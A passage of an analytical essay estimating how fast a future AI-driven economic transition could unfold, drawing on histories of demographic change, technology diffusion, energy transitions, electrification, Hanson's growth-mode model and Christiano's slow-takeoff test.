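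Individual countries also fit the averages poorly. Britain's birth rate took 55 years to finish falling (1884 to 1939), while Denmark's, which started two years later, took 97. Brazil's took 54 years from 1956 and Turkey's 50 from 1959, only slightly less than Britain's. Brazil's rate fell by 0.58 a year, much faster than Britain's, but it had further to fall. Comparing only the slopes would therefore suggest a large acceleration between Britain and Brazil, even though the durations are almost the same.

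### Catch-up growth and the frontier

Countries that industrialised later grew faster mainly because they could copy. Britain had to wait for someone to invent each machine and then for others to make it reliable. Taiwan could buy machines that already worked, and copy the factories and schools that went with them. Economists call this catch-up growth. It tends to slow as a country's methods approach the most productive in use anywhere, because there is less left to copy.

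Catching up with the leading country is not automatic. Income per person in Latin America stayed at roughly a quarter of the leader's for about a century. Lists of fast followers therefore leave out many countries that had the same opportunity but did not catch up.

The demographic evidence also points to copying. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner tried to predict when each country's birth rate would start to fall. Income alone predicted this badly, scoring 0.08 on a measure of fit where higher is better. Adding the number of countries whose birth rates had already started falling raised the score to 0.36. The effect was strongest when those countries were both nearby and similar in language.

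*Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space* (Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2024) uses a model to explain why later transitions were faster. In the model, production methods and medicine begin to improve in Britain and spread slowly outwards, and countries differ only in their distance from Britain. Each country goes through its transition faster than the ones before it, much as in the data. The model contains only one transition at the frontier, so the followers' acceleration cannot be a sign that frontier transitions were getting faster.

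How far a country was behind the leading countries evidently affected the speed of its transition much more than the date did. If transitions had sped up simply because the world was more modern, growth in the leading countries should have sped up too. Pritchett (1997) found no obvious acceleration among the rich countries as a group. When he extended the 1870–1929 trend in US income per person to 1994, the prediction was off by only 10%. American growth barely changed over the century, yet for part of that time Taiwan and China were doubling their incomes in little more than a decade.

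Fast followers weaken the argument that a transition must be slow because people and institutions cannot change quickly. In 1950, 13% of children born in Taiwan died before the age of five, and now about half a percent do. A society can go from poor and agrarian to rich and industrial within one lifetime if the methods already exist. A new transition at the frontier could be similarly quick if its methods also arrived quickly, but the followers are no evidence that they would, because they used methods invented elsewhere. Even without having to invent the methods, the fastest followers took decades. Their record is a better guide to how quickly other countries could adopt a new way of producing than to how long the first country would take to develop it.

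Industrialisation is still unfinished worldwide. The demographic transition began in northern Europe in the late eighteenth century and has now reached nearly every country, but income per person in Niger and Madagascar fell on average between 1960 and 2020. The table starts with Britain and ends with the world, and it marks entries that combine a start date from one measure with the conventional end date.

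| What is timed | Place | Start | End | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional dates | Britain | 1760 | 1840 | 80 |
| Conventional start to fastest growth of total output | Britain | 1760 | 1857 | 97 |
| Earnings grow more slowly than output per worker (disputed) | Britain | 1770 | 1830 | 60 |
| First rise in growth of output per person to modern rate | England, then Britain | 1663 | 1822 | About 160 |
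| The same, with Greasley and colleagues' dates | England, then Britain | 1582 | 1853 | About 270 |
| First productivity growth to faster productivity growth | England | 1600 | 1810 | About 210 |
| Workers begin leaving farming (conventional end) | England | 1600 | 1840 | About 240 |
| Income per person doubles | Britain | 1770 | About 1876 | About 105 |
| Income per person doubles, on average | Taiwan | 1950 | 2016 | About 13 per doubling |
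| Fall in birth rate | Britain | 1884 | 1939 | 55 |
| Fall in birth rate | Turkey | 1959 | 2009 | 50 |
| Fall in death rate and birth rate together | Britain | 1793 | 1961 | 168 |
| Demographic transition begins in nearly every country | World | Late 18th century | Early 21st century | More than 200 |
| Sustained industrial growth reaches every country | World | 1760 | Unfinished in 2020 | More than 260 |

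## How long single technologies took to spread

Forecasters have hundreds of cases of single technologies spreading, compared with two for farming and industry, because each technology reached many countries at different dates. No single one of these technologies was a civilisational transition, but a transition happens largely through people adopting such technologies, so the time they took to spread is evidence about how long the next transition will take to spread.

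### From invention to first use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars and the internet. For each country and technology, they estimated the adoption lag, the years between the invention and the country's first use of it. The lag averaged 47 years, with a median of 35. The version they published in 2010 gives an average of 45.

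Comin and Hobijn did not look up the year of first use. They inferred it from how use of the technology grew afterwards. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, apply a later version of the method and give the basic curve as

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much a country produces with the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so the term in brackets is the number of years since the country adopted the technology. The constant a reflects how heavily the country uses it, and b is a long-run trend. A logarithm climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so if growth in use is still slowing sharply, the country probably started recently. Comin and Hobijn fitted the curve to the United States, assumed b and c were the same everywhere, and then estimated a and D for each other country. For steam and motor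 ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788, they estimate adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

The method often fails. For 394 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, it estimated that the country adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn attribute these estimates to noisy data, upheavals such as civil wars, and records that begin too late. They kept 836 estimates.

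Among these technologies, the newer ones spread much faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later had an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn point out that this cannot go on forever. At that rate, a technology invented about 35 years after the personal computer would have no lag at all.

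Some of the acceleration is an artefact of the data ending in 2003. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten years of figures, so the internet's average includes only countries whose figures began by about 1993. Slower countries are missing, much as unfinished declines are missing from the averages for birth rates. But the cut-off matters far less for nineteenth-century technologies, and lags were already falling in that century.

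Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Start of the count | Average adoption lag (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954, first silicon cell | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973, General Motors prototype | 37 |
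| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | 2 |

The gap between solar power and 4G is partly due to the start dates. The count for solar begins with a cell at Bell Labs, decades before anyone could sell much solar electricity, while the count for 4G begins with a commercial service. The 4G figure also measures how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. The oldest entries are rough because they depend heavily on the model. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) reports an earlier estimate of 130 years for spindles, compared with 117 here.

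A technology can also arrive in a country long before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, measured when technologies arrived in each country separately from how intensively people used them. They found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner and sooner after their invention, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in intensity of use has widened. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as rich ones. Countries do catch up on any given technology, though. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) puts the rate at 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years.

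An average lag of 41 or 47 years is therefore not a spread time in the sense used here, because it ends at first use and most users come later. If people everywhere can reach a technology over the internet, the lag to first use could be close to zero, and we would still know little about how soon most of them will depend on it.

### Fast and slow energy transitions

Energy researchers have long disagreed about how quickly a country or the world can change its main energy sources. The geographer Vaclav Smil argues that it always takes decades, and longer where the existing system is larger. By his figures, coal reached a quarter of world energy supply in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines opened in England. Oil reached the same share in 1953, about ninety years after the first commercial well in Pennsylvania.

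In *How long will it take?*, Sovacool (2016) doubted that change was always so slow. In *The history and politics of energy transitions*, a working paper from the same year, he collected ten cases in which a fuel or device gained a quarter of its market, or in one case lost it, within 1 to 16 years. Nuclear power rose from 4% of French electricity in 1970 to almost 40% in 1982. Natural gas rose from less than 2% of Dutch energy in 1959 to 50% in 1971, after the discovery of a giant gas field at Groningen. A government programme in China raised the market share of improved cookstoves from under 1% in 1982 to more than 80% in 1998.

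Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that Sovacool had measured the fast cases differently from the slow ones. His durations end at 25% of the market, while those in much of the historical literature end at 50%. They say this halves his durations, so they double most of them, which gives a range of 6 to 32 years.

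That correction looks too large. Grubler and colleagues assume that market shares follow a logistic curve, on which the time between two shares is proportional to the difference in ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share. Going from 1% to 25% covers 3.5 units on this scale and going from 1% to 50% covers 4.6, so the right multiplier is about 1.3 for a technology that eventually takes the whole market. Sovacool's slowest case then becomes 21 years instead of 32. The slow cases Grubler and colleagues compare with his, from twentieth-century western Europe, took 47 to 69 years, so the choice of threshold explains only a small part of the difference.

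Their other objections are stronger. Sovacool's fastest case is Brazil's switch to flex-fuel cars, which can run on petrol or ethanol. These made up 90% of new cars sold in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied just 18% of the energy used in Brazilian road transport. Even when sales change very quickly, the cars on the road are replaced only as they wear out. In the United States, catalytic converters went into every new car within a year but took ten years to reach 80% of the fleet.

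Sovacool also starts counting at 1% of the market. By then engineers have usually spent decades making the technology work, often in another country. Grubler and colleagues cite research on 16 energy technologies that took an average of 22 years to go from first commercial sales to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and catalytic cracking (a method of refining oil) got through this early period unusually fast, partly because military buyers around the Second World War cared little about price.

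The size of a change also affects how long it takes. Grubler and colleagues compared transport in the United States and the Soviet Union, measuring how long each change took to go from 10% to 90% complete.

| Change | United States (years) | Soviet Union (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 | 13 |
| Upgrading existing railway track | 26 | 27 |
| Building the railway network | 54 | 37, then 44 in a second wave |
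| Building all transport networks | 80 | 80 |

Two countries with opposite economic systems took almost equally long to make most of these changes, which suggests that the pace depended more on the task than on who was in charge. Fouquet (2016), in *Historical energy transitions*, also found that the fastest change within a single sector took thirty years and that changes across a whole economy took much longer.

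The first country to go through a civilisational transition would seem to need new networks and institutions, which would put the transition in the bottom row of the table. Sovacool's cases mostly belong in the top row. They show that people can replace one device with a better one very quickly when the new device already works and fits the existing system. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which row it belongs in. AI runs on existing computers and networks, but factories, hospitals and courts may have to change a great deal to make full use of it.

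### Why steam and electricity took so long

Steam power reached factories half a century after Newcomen's engine of 1712, and ships and trains about a century after it. Crawford traces most of this delay to the engine itself. Newcomen's design, which pumped water out of mines, produced a back-and-forth motion that suits a pump but cannot turn a millstone. For a while, the best way to run a factory on steam was to pump water uphill and let it flow back over a water wheel. The engine also burned so much coal that it paid only where coal was cheap, mostly at coal mines.

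James Watt's improvements gave the steam engine smooth rotary motion and much better fuel economy, but his engine was still too heavy for a locomotive. Locomotives became practical only with high-pressure steam. Engines took even longer to spread on farms because heavy steam machinery damaged the soil, and the tractor succeeded only in the early twentieth century, with the internal combustion engine. In the meantime, railways increased the demand for horses, which were needed to carry goods between the station and the farm. An American agricultural census of 1860 recorded how much the number of horses had grown.

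Electric motors spread slowly for a different reason. Good motors were available long before most factories had much use for them. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories at the turn of the century, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

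In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the engine with an electric motor and keeping the shaft. This changed little, because the machines still had to stand in line along the shaft. The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Factories began to adopt it in the 1920s, and could then arrange their machines in the order in which work moved through the building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

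Hardly any owner wanted to rebuild a factory that still worked. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, quotes David's explanation that replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" did not pay. The new layout therefore spread largely as old buildings wore out and new ones went up. American manufacturing productivity began to grow markedly faster after the First World War, about forty years after the first power stations. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute this faster growth to the new kind of factory.

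Better engineering shortened the first delay, so a technology that improves quickly could get through a similar period in years. Better motors would have done much less to shorten the second, because a factory owner's problem in 1905 was the building. New firms with no old plant to protect could have moved sooner, and the same may be true of firms that start out with AI.

### The argument that AI will take decades

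Crawford concludes from these cases that the first version of a technology is too weak, costly or unreliable for most jobs. It succeeds in a few and spreads to others as it improves, but the largest gains come only after people redesign whole systems around it. In October 2024, he thought AI was following this path. It was good at helping programmers and making images, but it had little memory, planned badly and was too unreliable for many jobs. Some of that list is now out of date. He expected work already under way to solve these problems, but still guessed that the whole transition would take decades.

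He measures from the first practical machine until the older technology was fully obsolete, which is about the longest span anyone could choose. Farm horses were still ploughing two hundred years after Newcomen's steam engine, but steam had changed the British economy well before then. Forecasters should therefore expect AI to transform most work sooner than the last of the old methods disappear.

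Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reach a similar conclusion by dividing the process into stages. In Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the first stage is the invention of methods, such as large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The second is innovation, which turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. The third is diffusion, in which people first try the products and later adapt how they work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which examines their essay, lists four stages because it separates the decision to use a product from the slower changes to organisations, laws and habits.

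The stages matter to the argument because one can move quickly while the next moves slowly. A new model can appear every few months, but a hospital cannot rewrite its procedures that often. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the later stages slow the earlier ones, because developers learn what is wrong with a system by watching people use it. Each round of improvement therefore has to wait until the previous one reaches users.

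The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because developers have to test each improvement on real roads. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects will arrive over decades. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they describe their view as "almost tautological" and say that people who adopted it because the model GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. This is consistent, since a weak model is little evidence of how long organisations take to adapt. For the same reason, an impressive model would not refute their view.

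### When the clock started

Any such duration depends on the starting point, as Sovacool shows in his own cases. Air conditioning took 16 years to go from 1% to 25% of American homes, counting from 1947, when cheap window units arrived, but Willis Carrier had built the first modern system in 1902. Brazil's change to flex-fuel cars took one year from the start of the national programme and more than eighty from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. The time before steam was used for transport also falls from about a century to less than forty years when counted from Watt's patent of 1769 instead of Newcomen's engine.

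AI's spread could be dated from 1956, when researchers first met under that name; from 2017, when the design behind today's language models appeared; or from 2022, when ChatGPT was released. If AI takes forty years, as electric motors did to go from the first power stations to half of factory power, those starting points give 1996, 2057 and 2062, and the first is already wrong. People who expect a fast transition can fairly argue that much of the slow early work on AI is over, and that Crawford counts such work as part of the delay in his older cases.

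This reply is weaker against David's evidence than against the steam engine. Any nearby factory could buy electricity from a power station, so the closest match in AI is the release of a commercial product. With that match, the history of electrification still points to the 2060s, unless AI is easier to build into a workplace than electric motors were.

### Adoption and the speed of the technology itself

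A slow spread does not limit how fast the technology itself improves. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the best methods available anywhere improve at a steady rate g, and each country uses methods that are D years old. Its productivity in year t is then

A = A₀ e^(g(t − D))

where A₀ is a constant. A longer lag makes the country poorer at any given date, but its productivity still grows at the rate g, however large D is. If g rose from 2% to 10% a year, a country with a fixed lag of 15 years would see the same increase 15 years later. In this model, long lags delay an acceleration without making it any smaller.

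The model takes g as given, so it cannot settle whether improvement depends on use. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does. If developers need feedback from hospitals and law firms to improve their systems, slow adoption both raises D and lowers g. Second Thoughts gives the usual reply that some valuable skills, such as programming, may be easier to develop inside a laboratory, and that a system that masters them might pick up other skills with little outside feedback.

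When applying the history of adoption to AI, I would put most weight on the fact that the records of ships, motors and cookstoves measure how quickly people took up things that others had already developed. They are good evidence about when most workers will use a given AI system, but much weaker evidence about how capable the best systems will be by then or how long the transition will take inside the companies that build them.

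### AI adoption so far

Individuals took up AI quickly. Second Thoughts, citing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years, but a computer was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. Most people also used AI rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Comin and Mestieri found the same gap across countries between when a technology arrives and how intensively people use it.

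The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to the same Census question reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. On a logistic curve, that pace would take AI from 5% of firms to 50% in about eight years, compared with roughly twenty for electric motors in factories. Rounding in the percentages alone could put the AI estimate anywhere from six to ten years. The comparison also overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI at all, while David's figures measure how much of the work the motors did.

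McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that are expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

The software industry shows the same lag. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code is one step in making software, and the other steps had not sped up as much. Similarly, a factory that bought an electric motor but kept its overhead shaft would have gained less than the motor made possible.

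## Extrapolating from history as a few distinct growth modes

The durations given so far come from very different evidence, such as wages, shipping records and scars on grain, so the transitions are hard to compare. Robin Hanson's model avoids this problem by using a single series, world output, for both farming and industry. In the model, the economy grows at a constant rate for a very long time and then shifts to a much faster one. Hanson calls each of these periods a growth mode and uses the past modes to estimate when the next will start and how fast the economy will grow during it.

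### World output over two million years

Most of Hanson's figures come from the economist Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. From 1820 he had income figures compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison. In those figures, until the Second World War, population grew one percentage point a year faster for every extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long assumed that this relationship had also held in all earlier periods, and used it to estimate incomes before 1820 from population growth.

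Population grew very slowly before 1800, so this method puts early incomes close to subsistence. Income per person in the series only doubles between one million BCE and 1800, while population grows about 7,000-fold, so De Long's output figures for nearly all of history reflect little more than population size.

De Long also adjusted growth since 1800 to account for new kinds of goods. He judged that about three quarters of world spending went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth since then by an extra factor of four. Hanson used the adjusted series, in which world output doubled every 15 years between 1950 and 2000. Without the adjustment, it doubled every 18 years.

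Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. With De Long's figure of 4 million for 10,000 BCE, that makes 8.6 doublings in two million years, or one every 230,000 years. The model's account of the hunting era depends almost entirely on these three numbers.

### Adding exponentials together

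In the first version of the model, world output is a sum of terms that each grow at a constant rate:

Y(t) = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t) + …

A fast-growing term can start out so small that it has no visible effect for a long time, until it overtakes the others and determines how fast the whole economy grows. Early farmers fit this description fairly well, since they lived alongside hunters for thousands of years before there were enough of them to change how fast the world's population grew.

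Three terms, one each for hunting, farming and industry, gave a visibly poor fit to the data. Hanson added a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, which was the largest term from 1730 to 1903. He could not find a natural interpretation for it. When the terms are simply added together, the two growth rates alone determine how quickly one mode gives way to another. Going straight from farming to an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years would have taken about a century. The actual change was slower, and the fourth term accounts for the difference.

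### How abrupt each transition was

Hanson's preferred version drops the fourth term and lets the abruptness of each transition vary. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When a is 1, it is the sum of the two modes. When a is very large, the economy switches almost instantly to whichever mode is bigger, and as a approaches zero, the transition becomes arbitrarily slow. A high a means the two modes are substitutes, and a low a means they are complements.

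The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the rates of the two modes:

g = (1 − s)gₓ + s·g_y, where s = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight s rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve, taking about 4.4 / (a(g_y − gₓ)) years to go from 10% to 90%. This interval gives a length for each transition. Hanson's May 2000 paper reports these results and includes the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

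| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings while dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 16 | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | About 150 times | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | About 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | At least 9.2 | About 140 times | 0.094 |

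On these figures, the transition to farming took about 2,400 years and the transition to industry about 430. The farming transition was still the more abrupt of the two in the model, with a much higher value of a, because a measures abruptness relative to the speed of growth. Farming output took 909 years to double, so the transition to farming lasted less than three doubling times. The transition to industry lasted 68 doubling times, measured at the growth rate industry is approaching. With farming's value of a, it would have taken about 17 years.

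Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting outright, whereas industry and farming helped each other because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better tools for farms. It may matter at least as much that countries industrialised at different dates. World output would then have sped up gradually even if each country had industrialised overnight. The model does not include separate countries, so a slow spread between them can only appear as a low a.

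The low a also has the odd consequence that the model's industrial transition runs from about 1806 to 2234. Hanson accepted this, writing in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the transition was "not over yet" and that growth was still heading for a six-year doubling time. The model implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman's figures show that it only doubled. Standard statistics make no allowance for new goods, but that accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

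### Whether transitions shrink as growth speeds up

Hanson observes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that the transitions to farming and industry each took much less time than the old economy needed to double. Even the slowest estimates in the previous sections fit this rule. The transition to farming took thousands of years, while the foraging economy doubled every 224,000 years. British industrialisation took less than three centuries, while the farming economy doubled about every 900 years. If the rule holds for today's economy, the next transition would take at most 15 or 20 years.

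However, the rule is loose. By the CES figures, the transition to farming took about 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time, while the transition to industry took 47% of the farming economy's, a 44-fold difference. Measured in years, the two transitions differ less than sixfold. Someone who expected the next transition to take centuries could cite the same figures to argue that length in years is the steadier guide.

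With only two cases, local durations do not settle which unit to use, because the answer depends on how historians date the Industrial Revolution. Goth's figures of 2,000 years for farming and 80 for British industry differ 25-fold in years but only about tenfold as shares of the preceding doubling time, which favours Hanson's approach. If British industrialisation took 240 years instead, the two transitions are again closer when measured in years.

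### Projecting the next mode

To forecast, Hanson treats the number of doublings in each mode and the speed-up from one mode to the next as independent draws from fixed distributions. Each past value is then a sample of what could come next.

If the next speed-up matches one of the earlier ones, of about 150, 250 and 140 times, industry's doubling time of 6.3 years would fall to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". He is more tentative in the abstract of the December 2000 version, where he writes that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time in days.

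The estimate has changed with the model. Hanson first announced it in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) as a range of one month to four years. The plain sum in the May 2000 paper gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The two longest figures come from counting the unexplained 58-year mode as real. Comparing industry directly with farming instead gives about three weeks to three months.

All the CES estimates also start from a six-year doubling time, which the world economy has not reached. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson says the economy doubles about every 15 years and could speed up by 60 to 250 times, and concludes that it would then double in a week to a month. That range fits a six-year doubling time, whereas starting from 15 years gives about three weeks to three months.

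The model also implies how long the next transition would take. If output came to double every 2.3 weeks and the change were as gradual as the industrial one, growth would go from 10% to 90% of the way to its new rate in about three years. If the change were as abrupt as the one to farming, this would take about six weeks. In Hanson's gradual example, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, raising that year's growth rate by 6% (from 5% to 5.3%, say). By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

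This is the strongest case in the historical record for a very fast transition, but it assumes that *a* is constant across history, and Hanson's two values of *a* differ 25-fold. If the slow spread of industry accounts for much of the lower, industrial value, that value describes how long a change takes to spread across the world, and a transition within a single country could be quicker.

The model does much worse on timing. Hanson calculated when the next mode would arrive if the industrial mode lasted as many doublings as each earlier mode did.

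| Version of the model | Earlier mode used as a guide | Next mode arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 58-year mode | 1963 |
| Plain sum | Farming | 2032 |
| Plain sum | Hunting | 2066 |
| Plain sum | Brain size | 2162 |
| CES, counting doublings of world output | Farming | 1976 |
| CES, counting doublings of world output | Hunting | 1996 |
| CES, counting doublings of world output | Brain size | 2072 |
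| CES, counting doublings of the mode itself | Farming and hunting | 2067 and 2075 |
| CES, counting doublings of the mode itself | Brain size | 2120 |

Both dates that the preferred version derives from human history had already passed when Hanson published them. He later wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the world seemed "already overdue for another transition". The missed dates do not refute the model, because two examples are little evidence of how much the lengths of modes vary, and industry may be a long mode. But they leave the animal-brain mode as the only basis for a forecast, unless the forecaster counts the doublings of the industrial mode itself. That moves the dates by about 80 to 90 years, and the data give no reason to prefer either way of counting.

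Someone using the method before industry existed, with only brains, hunting and farming as data, would have expected from the earlier speed-ups a new mode that doubled every four to six years. That is close to the CES figure for industry, and roughly three to five times as fast as the world has grown recently. Their forecast of when the new mode would arrive would have been badly wrong. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings, and if farming had lasted as many, at 909 years each, it would have dominated until about 3200 CE.

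The same error in the number of doublings shifts the date by far fewer years when the economy grows fast. The gap between 7.6 and 8.9 doublings is over a thousand years under farming and about twenty years now. The dates in the table therefore fall in a fairly narrow range mostly because the economy already grows fast, and the range would be similar even if the number of doublings followed no rule.

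### Few cases and many parameters

Each version of the model has eight adjustable parameters. The sum has four growth rates and four starting sizes, and the CES version has three of each plus two values of a. Eight parameters is not excessive for 54 data points, but the points are not independent. Hanson notes that the main errors come from swings in output lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so errors at neighbouring points tend to be in the same direction.

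The forecast is based only on the shifts to farming and industry. Hanson gets a third speed-up by comparing hunting with brain growth, but he admits the two are not directly comparable, since a bigger brain is not obviously a bigger economy. The three speed-ups are within a factor of two of one another, but this apparent pattern depends on that hunting comparison and on a future growth rate for industry.

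Hanson tested the model on data not used to fit it. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, the plain sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version forecast 22-fold growth because it dated the industrial transition to about 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

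The sum's success is less impressive than it sounds because industry was already well under way by 1900. The model only had to continue an existing acceleration, whereas forecasting the next mode means predicting an acceleration before it begins. The 37-fold figure also includes the allowance for new goods. Without it, De Long's estimates grow only 19-fold.

A theory of why growth rates jump would improve the forecast more than a better fit to the data would. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a bigger economy has more chances to find one. Either idea would explain why transitions come after a certain amount of growth, but not why the new mode should be a hundred times faster or why there should be another one.

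Holden Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but he still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

### Why Hanson uses growth modes

Hanson bases his model partly on how economists and historians already describe growth. Economists usually describe the last half-century as exponential growth, and many model the Industrial Revolution as a move from one steady rate to another. Historians tend to divide the past into hunting, farming and industry. As far as Hanson knew, nobody had fitted this common description to the data. The main alternative is a single curve that accelerates continuously. The best-fitting simple curve of this kind had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for Hanson's models, and reached infinite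 output in 2004. Hanson's models had far more parameters, so some of their better fit was to be expected.

Hanson also looked for signs that the industrial mode had existed on a small scale before it took over, as the model requires. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He takes this as weak evidence that the new mode was a network of specialists sharing knowledge. It is weak partly because he could have counted many other things. Plenty of activities grow faster than the economy for a while, and as Hanson points out, almost all of them slow down once they become large.

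His argument for taking the forecast seriously is more modest than the forecast itself. He thinks it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". A similar forecast made before farming or industry would have looked just as absurd. That is a good reason not to dismiss rapid growth out of hand, but the same argument could be made for any extreme forecast, including ones that turned out to be wrong.

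### Christiano's test for a sudden transition

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to define a sudden transition without a model of history. He wanted to define a slow takeoff, in which AI comes to dominate the economy gradually enough for people to see it coming. In his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. More generally, a doubling in n years should come after one that took no more than 4n years.

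Christiano expects AI to meet this condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes his view partly to the common-sense idea that before anyone can build a very impressive machine, someone can probably build a slightly worse one, which will already affect the economy.

A commenter under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out what the condition requires if AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is the sum of human and AI output. Suppose human output stays at one unit while AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two units to four. In the four years before that, AI output had grown from almost nothing to one unit, which had already doubled the total. The takeoff is therefore slow if AI output grows less than about threefold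 a year, and sudden if it grows faster.

Hanson's next mode would be sudden by this definition, even if a had the same value as in the gradual industrial transition. In his example, world output grows by only a little over half in the four years before it first doubles within a single year.

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, looked for past cases where world output failed Christiano's condition. The group took historical estimates of world output, mostly De Long's, and checked how long each doubling took and whether a doubling no more than four times as long had come before it.

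AI Impacts found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, and had apparently never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. AI Impacts considers this second case less clear because there are so few earlier estimates. At the growth rate in the last of them, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

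A third candidate nearly passed the test. World output more than doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. The candidate fails only because output had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery, and AI Impacts doubts that this is the kind of case they were looking for.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. In De Long's figures, output doubled in the fifty years after 1800, but it had more than doubled in the two centuries before that. Someone watching world output would therefore have had the kind of warning Christiano expects from AI. There was no such warning before the shift to farming, which agrees with Hanson's finding that farming was the more abrupt change.

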